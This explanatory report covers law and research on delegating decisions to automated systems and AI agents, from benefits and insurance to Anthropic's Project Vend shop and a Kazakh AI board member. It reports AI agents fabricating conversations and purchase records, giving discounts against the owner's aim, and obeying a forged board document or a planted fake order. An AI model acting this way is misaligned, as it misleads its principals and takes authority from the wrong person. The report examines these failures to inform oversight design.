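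This test is sensible because it depends on what people do with the output. But applying it requires evidence of how strongly they draw on that output, and a rejected borrower doesn't have that evidence. The test is easy to apply to a bank that lends to almost nobody with a low score, but harder to apply when staff depart from the score a fifth of the time.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions for automated decisions rather than a right. The new text would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, which would remove one of the stricter readings of the present law.

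The UK has already loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may generally make such decisions if they tell the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The older, stricter restrictions survive mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so they would cover many disability benefit claims. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so the definition could change without a new Act.

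If software proposes to refuse a discretionary disability grant and an official approves the refusal without reading the file, these laws treat the decision differently.

| Rule | Probable treatment of the refusal |
|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Outside the ban, because an official formally took part |
| Australia, the *Pintarich* majority | Perhaps no decision at all, because nobody reached a conclusion |
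| EU, Article 22 | Solely automated, so unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK, 2025 Act | Solely automated, and subject to the stricter rule because it uses health data |

The European and British laws deal best with cases where an official approves a decision without reading the file, but only if somebody finds out. An agency's records will show a named person's approval whether or not that person read the file.

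### Software may approve, but a clinician must refuse

US health insurers often require a doctor to get approval before they will pay for a treatment. Insurers increasingly use software to assess whether the treatment is medically necessary. Some laws treat approvals and denials differently.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI and other software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional has to make that determination, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The software also can't base its output only on data about groups of patients, which is close to the rule against fettering. In practice, the law leaves room for software to approve routine requests. (One sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity to a clinician, which on a strict reading might cover approvals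 too.)

Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people, applies the same idea in its WISeR model. The trial began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Software may help to approve a request, but a licensed clinician must endorse any recommendation not to pay.

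There are two good reasons for the law to let software approve care but require a clinician for refusals. A wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health. An insurer also saves money by refusing, so it has more motive to tolerate software that refuses too much than software that approves too much. In Utah, Doctronic's software may also approve but not finally refuse, but there the first reason counts against this rule, because the danger to the patient comes from a wrong renewal.

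A less obvious advantage of this arrangement is that even a poor reviewer cannot add wrongful refusals. Suppose software receives 1,000 requests, approves 850 and proposes to refuse 150, of which 50 deserve approval. A clinician who catches 60% of those 50 mistakes leaves 20 patients wrongly refused, and one who catches 20% leaves 40, which is still fewer than 50. Neither can make matters worse for the 850, because she never sees their requests. In ordinary review, a poor reviewer can also overturn correct approvals, but here her mistakes on the 100 correct refusals can only lead to extra approvals.

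That calculation assumes that the clinician looks at the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is right, doctors signed every refusal but could have caught very few errors. Arizona has tried to prevent this with a law that requires the insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Inspectors would still need records of how long the reviews took and how often they changed the result.

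### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, is the defendant in the best-known case about such software. Its tool nH Predict compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital. Families of patients in its private Medicare plans sued in 2023, alleging that the company used the estimates to cut off payment for nursing care that doctors considered necessary, and that it disciplined staff who deviated from the estimates. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care and doesn't decide coverage.

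In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. The insurance documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions, so using software in their place could breach the contract. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

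The plaintiffs' most quoted claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because patients win about nine in ten appeals. They also say only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals and one or two reversals, and nobody knows how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. But the low number of appeals is also worrying, because it means almost nobody uses the remedy meant to catch mistakes.

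Federal rules already required a physician or similar professional to review such refusals in private Medicare plans. If the allegations are true, the requirement failed because staff had to accept the machine's output.

The asymmetry between approvals and refusals leaves other problems even when reviewers are independent. The insurer controls how much the software approves, and can make it stricter and leave patients waiting in a longer queue. Some wrong approvals also do harm, because a needless operation can injure a patient. Under WISeR, the companies that employ the reviewing clinicians receive a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work, so they gain from refusals. States also generally can't apply insurance laws such as California's to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, and most Americans insured through a large employer are covered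 this way.

### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

All these laws assume that a person can correct the machine. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that rely on this assumption. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, and fourteen stress that people keep their discretion. The other seven require human involvement to be meaningful but don't define "meaningful" precisely.

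Green first objects that people aren't good at overseeing algorithms. The studies he reviews find that people defer to faulty advice, and that when they override an algorithm, they often make the result worse. US judges, for instance, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. The trials with clinicians are further evidence of deference.

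Green's second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives people false confidence in systems they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The court's condition made the tool sound safe without addressing whether it was accurate enough to use.

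Oversight can also shift blame from the people who provide a tool to the people who must check its results. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have checked the match, but the chief and the suppliers had given them a tool with that record.

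Green probably goes too far in concluding that human oversight can't provide the protection that policymakers want. He cites one evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the insurance example shows that the design of the task matters. A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong refusals could make an otherwise unacceptable system tolerable. But an agency has to show that its reviewers catch that many, and the laws Green surveyed rarely require such evidence.

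His own proposal would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the system without democratic approval. Robodebt would have been hard to justify this way, because government lawyers had advised in 2014 that calculating debts from averaged income was unlawful without new legislation. Publishing that advice could have stopped the scheme. Public approval is a weaker safeguard by itself, since voters who will never receive a debt letter may support a crackdown on welfare overpayments.

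### What administrative law offers

Legislatures have long delegated to bodies that know more than they do. A US agency that regulates drugs or pollution has more expertise than Congress and the courts, but it may drift from the purpose Congress gave it. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws five lessons from this history for the related question of when people who regulate AI or manage its risks should let AI systems do some of the work.

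1. Oversight involves a trade-off. Too much interference wastes the agency's expertise, and too little lets it pursue its own ends.
2. Delegation should be specific and limited. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be explicit when it hands over questions of major importance. Some decisions, perhaps including the use of autonomous AI by the military, may need to stay largely with people.
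3. Procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A court that can't tell whether a pollution limit is right can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons.
4. People affected by a decision should have a say, both because they know things that the agency doesn't and because it makes the result more legitimate.
5. Relying on somebody else's expertise is often reasonable.

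One of his examples is setting the threshold at which a company must test an AI system for dangerous abilities. Given clear guidance, an AI could do the research and propose a figure, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it.

Caputo presents these lessons as preliminary and doesn't apply them to benefits or insurance, but the third and fourth fit well. Robodebt's victims needed the agency to look at the evidence and hear from them before it claimed a debt. Neither step requires an official to understand the program. The second lesson is less useful in practice, because US courts have accepted very vague principles, and 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for lacking one.

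The third lesson also depends on getting the true reasons. A court can question an agency's officials, compare their explanation with records from the time of the decision, and send the decision back if the explanation was an afterthought. A language model's explanation is harder to test. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to check an AI's reasons better than courts can check a person's, by examining the model's internal workings or monitoring the reasoning it writes out as it works. Until those methods are reliable, a claimant who receives the machine's explanation could spend her 28 days answering the wrong reasons.

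## AI agents as shop managers and board members

A public authority usually needs a statute before it can let software make its decisions, but a shopkeeper can let an AI agent set her prices without one, because a bad price mostly costs her own money. The law is stricter with company directors, who may delegate most of the work but must keep directing it themselves. Since 2025, organisations have tried AI as both shop manager and board member. One agent ran a shop in San Francisco, and another program votes on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund.

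### Project Vend

In early 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in partnership with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment.

The instructions told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, that it owned a vending machine and should make a profit by selling popular products. It had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to its customers, Anthropic's staff, on the messaging service Slack. It could also pay Andon Labs staff by the hour to restock the fridge, and email wholesalers. The emails weren't real, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler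 without telling the agent.

The agent found suppliers quickly and refused orders for harmful goods, but it lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The cans cost $15 online, but the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Metal cubes became a craze after one employee's joke, and the agent priced them below what it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

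On 31 March, the AI agent running the shop invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was April Fools' Day, invented a meeting in which the episode was explained as a prank, and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

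### Adding procedures and a supervising agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep track of customers and collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. The business opened branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

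Anthropic counts compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. The agent had to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic.

The company also added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive to set sales targets and decide on requests for discounts and other favours. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full value of the sale. It granted roughly 89% of requests for leniency towards customers and refused more than a hundred. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite Seymour's management.

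Seymour ran on the same model as the agent it supervised, and Anthropic found that the two shared many blind spots. A reviewer built on the same model may miss an error because it would have made the same one, which is a different problem from a human reviewer missing an error because she trusts the machine.

### Bad prices and mistaken roles

The new tools and procedures mostly improved the agent's judgement within its job. They did less about errors over what the job was.

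| What the agent did | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| Priced metal cubes below cost | Judgement |
| Ignored $100 for a $15 drink | Judgement |
| Offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge | Role: it had no authority to hire (and the pay was below California's minimum wage) |
| Announced that a member of staff was now chief executive | Role: who was in charge |
| Promised to deliver goods in a blazer | Role: what it was |
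| Kept giving discounts to almost every customer | Aim: pleasing people instead of making a profit |

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the system in their newsroom and produced a fake board document that suspended the powers of Seymour, the chief executive. The agents accepted the document, and everything in the machine became free.

When an agent managing a shop sets a bad price, the shop loses a few dollars and the error shows up in the accounts. Checking prices won't reveal that the agent is wrong about who is in charge, because it can follow every procedure correctly while taking orders from the wrong person.

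The discounts are harder to classify. One unwise discount is bad judgement, but an agent that gives them habitually has in effect replaced the owner's aim with another. Anthropic suspects the model did this because it was trained to be helpful, and so treated customers as generously as a friend would.

### A shop with a three-year lease

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 budget, a payment card and internet access. The company told Luna to set up a shop and run it profitably. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices, opening hours and staff. It came much closer to strategic autonomy than Claudius did, because it decided what kind of shop to run. People still had to sign the lease, according to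 NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, and Andon Labs formally employs the staff.

The shop hasn't made a profit. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 of the budget remained after about five months. Revenue was about $20,000, roughly what the AI alone cost. Luna was charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25. Earlier, it had failed to schedule any staff, which closed the shop for three days. It had also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that another agent ordered 120 eggs for a café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm, although the café had no stove.

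These results fit poorly with a claim by Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, who said in June that he didn't think people could do much better than the AI. But he was talking about the vending machine, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him as saying that shops and cafés are messier. Lichtenberg also describes a test in which about 25 journalists sent requests to a newer agent. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, a clear improvement on 2025, but it lost track of several orders and recorded goods as bought when they weren't.

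Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Headlines in August described this as Luna firing someone. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it made the recommendation after Andon Labs told it to look up its rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Stan writes that Luna had issued warnings, while etailment mentions 27 late arrivals without a warning. Andon Labs had also stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

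### When an agent makes a bargain

Suppose Luna agrees to sell a $400 print for $250. Does the shop have to honour the price?

If a human clerk had agreed, the answer would depend on her authority. Actual authority is what the principal has given her, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority arises when the principal's own behaviour leads an outsider to reasonably believe that she has actual authority. In the English case *Freeman & Lockyer* (1964), a company's board let one director act as managing director without ever appointing him. He hired architects, and the company had to pay them. Similarly, a shop that puts a clerk behind the till has to honour her ordinary sales, even if it has privately told her not to give discounts.

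Neither US nor English law treats software as a legal agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, requires an agent to be a person and describes computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. The English High Court took a similar view in a 2007 tax case about software that arranged insurance contracts, reasoning that a legal agent must have a mind.

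The shop is still bound by the bargains Luna makes. If the program is an instrument, its offer is the shop's own. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. However, an employer can discipline a clerk who ignored instructions, and sometimes recover the loss from her, but the shop can do neither with Luna.

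The shop's best defence would be mistake, since a buyer generally can't enforce an offer that he knew was an error. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court applied this rule to two computer programs that had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. It asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, and ruled against the platform that had cancelled the trades. This test suits a fixed program better than a language model, which may set a price during a conversation no programmer foresaw. But the customer is a person, so a court can still ask what he knew. The Anthropic staff who tried to buy gold bars below market value would have had trouble claiming they didn't know the price was a mistake, while a customer who pays $250 for a $400 print could probably keep it.

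### Moffatt v Air Canada

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and the airline refused to pay. As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

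British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

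The case is famous, but its legal reach is limited. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It also decided the case on the basis of negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information that someone relies on), so it didn't need to consider whether the chatbot could make a contract. But the reasoning is hard to fault, and it would apply more strongly to an agent that takes payments from customers.

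In newer US rulings, judges have also focused on the company behind the software. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to argue that Workday, which sells screening software, was itself the employers' agent under discrimination law because the employers had let its software reject candidates. In March 2026, another judge there ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. The agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. No leading judgment seems to have settled whether a shopper must pay for something that his AI agent bought against his instructions.

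### What directors must decide themselves

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141 of the corporation statute requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" allow the board to delegate a great deal, and a Delaware company could probably let Luna run a shop. But every director must be a natural person, and the statute reserves some decisions to the board. For example, the board must approve a merger and, in general, recommend it to shareholders, and it can't delegate this even to a committee of its own members.

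Directors may rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts, but only within limits. In *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. They relied on a short talk by the chairman and did not read the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held them liable for gross negligence because they had not informed themselves.

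The section protects directors who rely on the company's own records or on reports from its staff or another "person" with expertise. An AI isn't a person, so a director who relies only on an AI's recommendation may not be covered. She is safer if an officer has checked the analysis and presents it as his own.

Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement. They can follow advice, but they must make up their own minds. The company's constitution and agreements it has properly made may restrict their future choices. In the litigation over Barings, a bank that collapsed in 1995 because of one trader's hidden losses, the courts held that directors who delegate keep a duty to supervise. A board could therefore lawfully adopt an AI's strategy if the directors understood it and could explain why they agreed.

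### The AI on Samruk-Kazyna's board

In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, which holds the Kazakh state's shares in major companies, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI system called SKAI was now a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. The system draws on board decisions going back to 2008. It can vote on strategy, finance and governance, according to Euronews (2025).

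By January 2026, SKAI had taken part in six meetings with three to seven items each. A fund official said that it gives an opinion on each item and bases its vote on that opinion. It voted in favour of almost all of them, as the other members did (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). Its 18 to 42 votes probably never changed a result. Its opinions may have had more influence, if the directors read them before voting.

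Kazakhstan's financial regulator doesn't accept that SKAI can be a director. ТАСС's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports its reply to an association of minority shareholders that had asked for a ruling. The regulator said that under the law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person can sit on a board, and state ownership makes no difference. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement and bears personal and fiduciary responsibility, including a duty of loyalty to the company. The Samruk-Kazyna fund's *Board of Directors* web page still listed SKAI as a member after that reply.

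If the regulator is right, SKAI's votes have no legal effect, and decisions stand only if enough human directors supported them. That condition is easy to meet when everyone agrees, but might not be met when the board is split. If SKAI broke a tie in favour of a ruinous purchase, the directors who had voted against it could hardly be held responsible for SKAI's vote. SKAI itself has no money to pay damages and no other board seats to lose. Responsibility would have to fall on the people who gave SKAI the vote or configured it, and no rule seems to establish which of them.

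SKAI's independence is also doubtful. The government owns the fund, and the official said that the underlying model belongs to a government ministry. The government could therefore retrain SKAI between board meetings, and a human director under that much shareholder control would not be considered independent.

Samruk-Kazyna could keep SKAI's analysis but remove its vote on the board. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi took this approach in 2024, when it gave an AI a seat on its board as a non-voting observer. Samruk-Kazyna's annual report also uses the name SKAI for a planned group of AI assistants for procurement, finance, investments and other areas. These assistants may well have more influence than the board vote, because they can shape proposals long before the board sees them.

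### A strategy nobody chose

The usual view is that a company can delegate operations but must keep control of strategy. Andon Market nominally follows this division. Its AI agent, Luna, writes in the blog post *On Running a Real Business* that it orders stock without prior approval but takes "strategic uncertainties" to "the Board".

A strategy can emerge from choices that nobody regarded as strategic. The management scholars Henry Mintzberg and James Waters called such strategies "emergent" in 1985. Suppose an upmarket grocer sells 1,000 products and lets an agent replace ten of them each week, within a small budget. The agent picks cheaper products because they sell faster. After a year it has replaced 520 products and the grocer is running a discount shop, although every order was within budget and none was worth raising with the board.

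This happens without AI as well. Intel began as a maker of memory chips, and its factories allocated production to whichever products earned the most per silicon wafer. Under that rule, capacity gradually shifted to microprocessors. By the time the executives decided to leave the main memory business in 1985, the company had already largely left it. The rule served Intel well, so an unplanned strategy needn't be a bad one. But Intel's executives eventually saw the pattern and chose it, and they could have reversed it.

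An agent may make such drift faster and harder to notice. Claudius's discounts amounted to a pricing policy its owners hadn't wanted, and they could see it because the shop was tiny and the customers were colleagues. Escalation helps little because an agent passes on only the questions it identifies as strategic. The choice of model can also set a strategy. Petersson likes Luna's kindness to staff, but etailment reports that more ruthless models were more profitable in his tests. A company that picks a model on profit alone is also choosing how it will treat its employees, perhaps without any director having considered the question.

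The law gives only partial protection. Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and in 2019 the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice-cream maker that allegedly had no such system for food safety. That duty mainly concerns legal violations and danger to people, so it wouldn't stop a grocer from gradually switching to cheaper, lower-quality goods.

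A board is responsible for a company's direction, but it can still lose control of that direction to an AI agent. To keep control, directors need to review the overall pattern of the agent's choices, such as how much of the product range has changed since last year and the average discount, as well as its exceptional decisions. They should take these figures from bank records and stock counts, because the agent's own notes may list goods it never bought.

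## How an agent's authority is limited, and what happens when it is exceeded

A shop has to put much more in writing for an AI agent on its refund desk than for a new clerk, because the clerk can start with a few written rules and learn the rest from colleagues, while the agent has only the habits it learned in training. The written limits on the agent's authority usually take six forms, shown here with invented values.

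- **Tools and data.** The agent can open the sales records and the returns policy, but not the payroll.
- **Spending caps.** It can pay up to £50 per refund and £1,000 a day.
- **Approval.** It can draft a goodwill payment, but a manager has to release the money.
- **Escalation triggers.** It passes a case on if the receipt is missing or the customer disputes its decision.
- **Logs.** The system records every request, the evidence and the payment in a file that the agent can't edit.
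- **Revocation.** A manager can cancel the agent's right to pay at any moment.

If the shop puts the £50 cap only in the agent's instructions, the cap works as long as the model follows them. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that anyone who can influence what an agent reads can steer how it interprets its job. For example, a customer's complaint might contain a fake order from the owner to pay £500. The agent could follow it, but a payment system with its own cap would still block the payment. However, no payment system can judge whether boots are "in reasonable condition", so some limits have to depend on the model.

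Tomašev and colleagues add that permissions should shrink as work passes from one agent to another. If the refund agent asks a second agent to examine a photograph, the second agent should get the photograph but no power to pay. For sensitive work, they would grant access for one task at a time and cancel it automatically when an agent behaves abnormally. They also discuss payment systems in which the principal signs a spending mandate. The mandate limits how much money a failed task can waste, but it doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as a leaked address.

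### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define the delegation envelope formally. An action $a$ is inside the envelope $D$ if it meets four conditions:

$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)\}$$

$A$ is the set of actions the agent could take. The semantic condition $\sigma$ requires the agent to have understood the task correctly, for example that the customer wants a refund and not an exchange. The evidentiary condition $\epsilon$ requires it to rely on acceptable evidence, such as the shop's sales record and the current returns policy. The procedural condition $\pi$ requires it to follow the permitted method, which might mean checking for an earlier refund and paying only to the original card. The institutional condition $\iota$ requires it to have the authority to act, which the refund agent lacks above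 £50. The agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or do nothing outside it.

An agent often can't be certain that all four conditions hold. In the probabilistic version, it may act only if

$$\Pr[\sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)] \ge \alpha(R(a))$$

where $R(a)$ is the severity of the action and the threshold $\alpha$ never falls as severity rises. Armesto and Kolb leave the threshold for each institution to choose. A simple way to set it is to compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of asking. Suppose a wrong refund loses the shop its full amount $L$, and a manager's time to check a request costs $k$. If the chance that all four conditions hold is $p$, paying without asking loses $(1-p)L$ on average. The agent should therefore pay only when

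$$p \ge 1 - \frac{k}{L}$$

The table applies this with invented numbers and $k$ = £2. With a blurred photograph, the agent is 90% sure that the goods are in reasonable condition and 99% sure that the receipt matches them. If these two conditions are independent and the other two are certain, $p$ is about 89%. A clear photograph raises $p$ to 97%.

| Request | Chance that all four conditions hold | Threshold | Result |
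|---|---|---|---|
| £15 mug, blurred photograph | 89% | 87% | Pays |
| £45 boots, blurred photograph | 89% | 96% | Asks the manager |
| £45 boots, clear photograph | 97% | 96% | Pays |
| £80 coat, clear photograph | 0% | 98% | Escalates |

The same blurred photograph is good enough for a mug but not for boots. The coat scores zero because it exceeds the agent's authority, regardless of confidence about the goods.

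For severe harms the threshold becomes impossible to meet. If a mistake would cost £1 million, the agent would need to be 99.9998% sure before acting alone. By the rule of three, it would take about 1.5 million cases without an error to show that it was that reliable, so in practice it should always ask. (The calculation assumes that the manager makes no mistakes, which is generous.)

The estimate of $p$ is the weakest part of the method. In the Boston clinic study, AMIE's confidence was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right, and a refund agent with the same fault would pay and escalate the wrong cases. The shop would do better to estimate $p$ from past decisions that staff have checked.

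A series of permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. An agent that isn't allowed to refund £80 for a coat might refund £40 twice. Armesto and Kolb therefore add conditions on the whole sequence, such as cumulative risk and the separation of duties. In their example, an institution lets someone draft payments and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment.

They also name some of the ways an agent can fail. "Misdelegation" is when an agent takes its authority from the wrong person, as Anthropic's vending agents did when they accepted the journalists' forged board document. "Overclosure" is the opposite failure, in which the agent escalates small, reversible actions that the policy allows. Both need measuring, because an agent that escalated everything would never exceed its authority but would be useless.

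The framework is a proposal and presents no new data, and both of its creators are executives at a company that builds agent systems. They acknowledge that "authorised" means only that the policy allows an action. If the returns policy is unfair, the agent can stay inside its envelope and still treat every customer unfairly.

### Three tiers of authority

Most organisations will not manage to assign a probability to every action. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a simpler three-tier scheme. Its main example is a group of agents that prepares hospital patients to go home.

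| Tier | Refund agent (invented) | Hospital discharge agents |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: acts without review | Pays refunds up to £50 | Read the patient's chart and compare medication lists |
| Advisory: proposes, and a person approves | Suggests a larger refund | Draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
| Prohibited: never, whatever its instructions | Raises its own cap | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient or change standing medication orders |

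The specification must also state when the agents stop. In the hospital, they give up if information has been missing from the chart for two hours, and they pass conflicts to a clinician after a set number of attempts. Arora and colleagues say designers must deliberately decide whether agents should keep trying, because agents often run out of control when nobody has made that decision.

Any change of model would require retesting the boundaries between tiers and the escalation rules, as well as accuracy. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has no comparable rule.

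A team would first have to show that it needs an agent. For the hospital, Arora and colleagues suggest setting a target in advance, such as cutting discharge delays by 20% over 90 patients. They reject an agent for reviewing computer code because a simpler program would do. They would also rule out agents for irreversible or high-stakes actions. Hospital discharge seems to fall into this category, but they allow it because a clinician signs every discharge. Its safety therefore depends heavily on how carefully clinicians read the agent's drafts. Two experienced practitioners advised on the scheme, but nobody has yet tested it in a working system.

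### When an agent should ask

Under Google DeepMind's proposal for "cognitive friction", an agent should question an unclear request even though the request is permitted and falls within its zone of indifference. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that agents will be reluctant to do this because training rewards them for following instructions and pleasing users. They compare the problem to the "authority gradient" in aviation, where a large difference in rank or experience can stop a junior crew member from voicing a concern.

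But if an agent asks for confirmation at every step, the person supervising it will start to approve its requests by habit. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want little friction for routine tasks and more when the stakes or the uncertainty rise. This is the same principle as the rising threshold.

There is some evidence that agents already stop to ask users for direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Other reasons included clarifying vague or incomplete requests (13%) and seeking approval (11%). Anthropic warns that Claude may still ask needless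 questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

### How much autonomy people give agents

Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

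Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but a person who has stopped approving steps will also have more to interrupt. In addition, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with safety. The figures don't show how many harmful actions went through before anyone stepped in.

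Anthropic studied a wider range of agents by looking at nearly a million actions that its customers' software took through Claude. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These numbers are reassuring for the average action. But 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and the published figures don't show whether people reviewed those actions. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), although complex tasks probably need it more. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't always tell real ones from simulations. Almost half were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo, and the mix could be very different in a hospital or a court.

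### Rules, goals and dishonesty

The problem can also lie with the principal, who may want the agent to break the rules without having to say so. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way people instruct a machine affects how much cheating they ask for.

In the first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six for every roll paid the most. Some made their own reports, and others delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

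| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 1, report 1" | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat by rule, a person has to write an instruction such as "if 1, report 6". With the dial, she can ask for profit and let the program misreport the numbers without telling it to. The results were similar in a second study, where people could choose whether to delegate.

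The dial may exaggerate the effect, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, and anyone who chose the setting next to it counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers used the reported rolls instead of these categories. Participants also had only a few cents at stake, and a solicitor or doctor who could lose a licence might behave differently.

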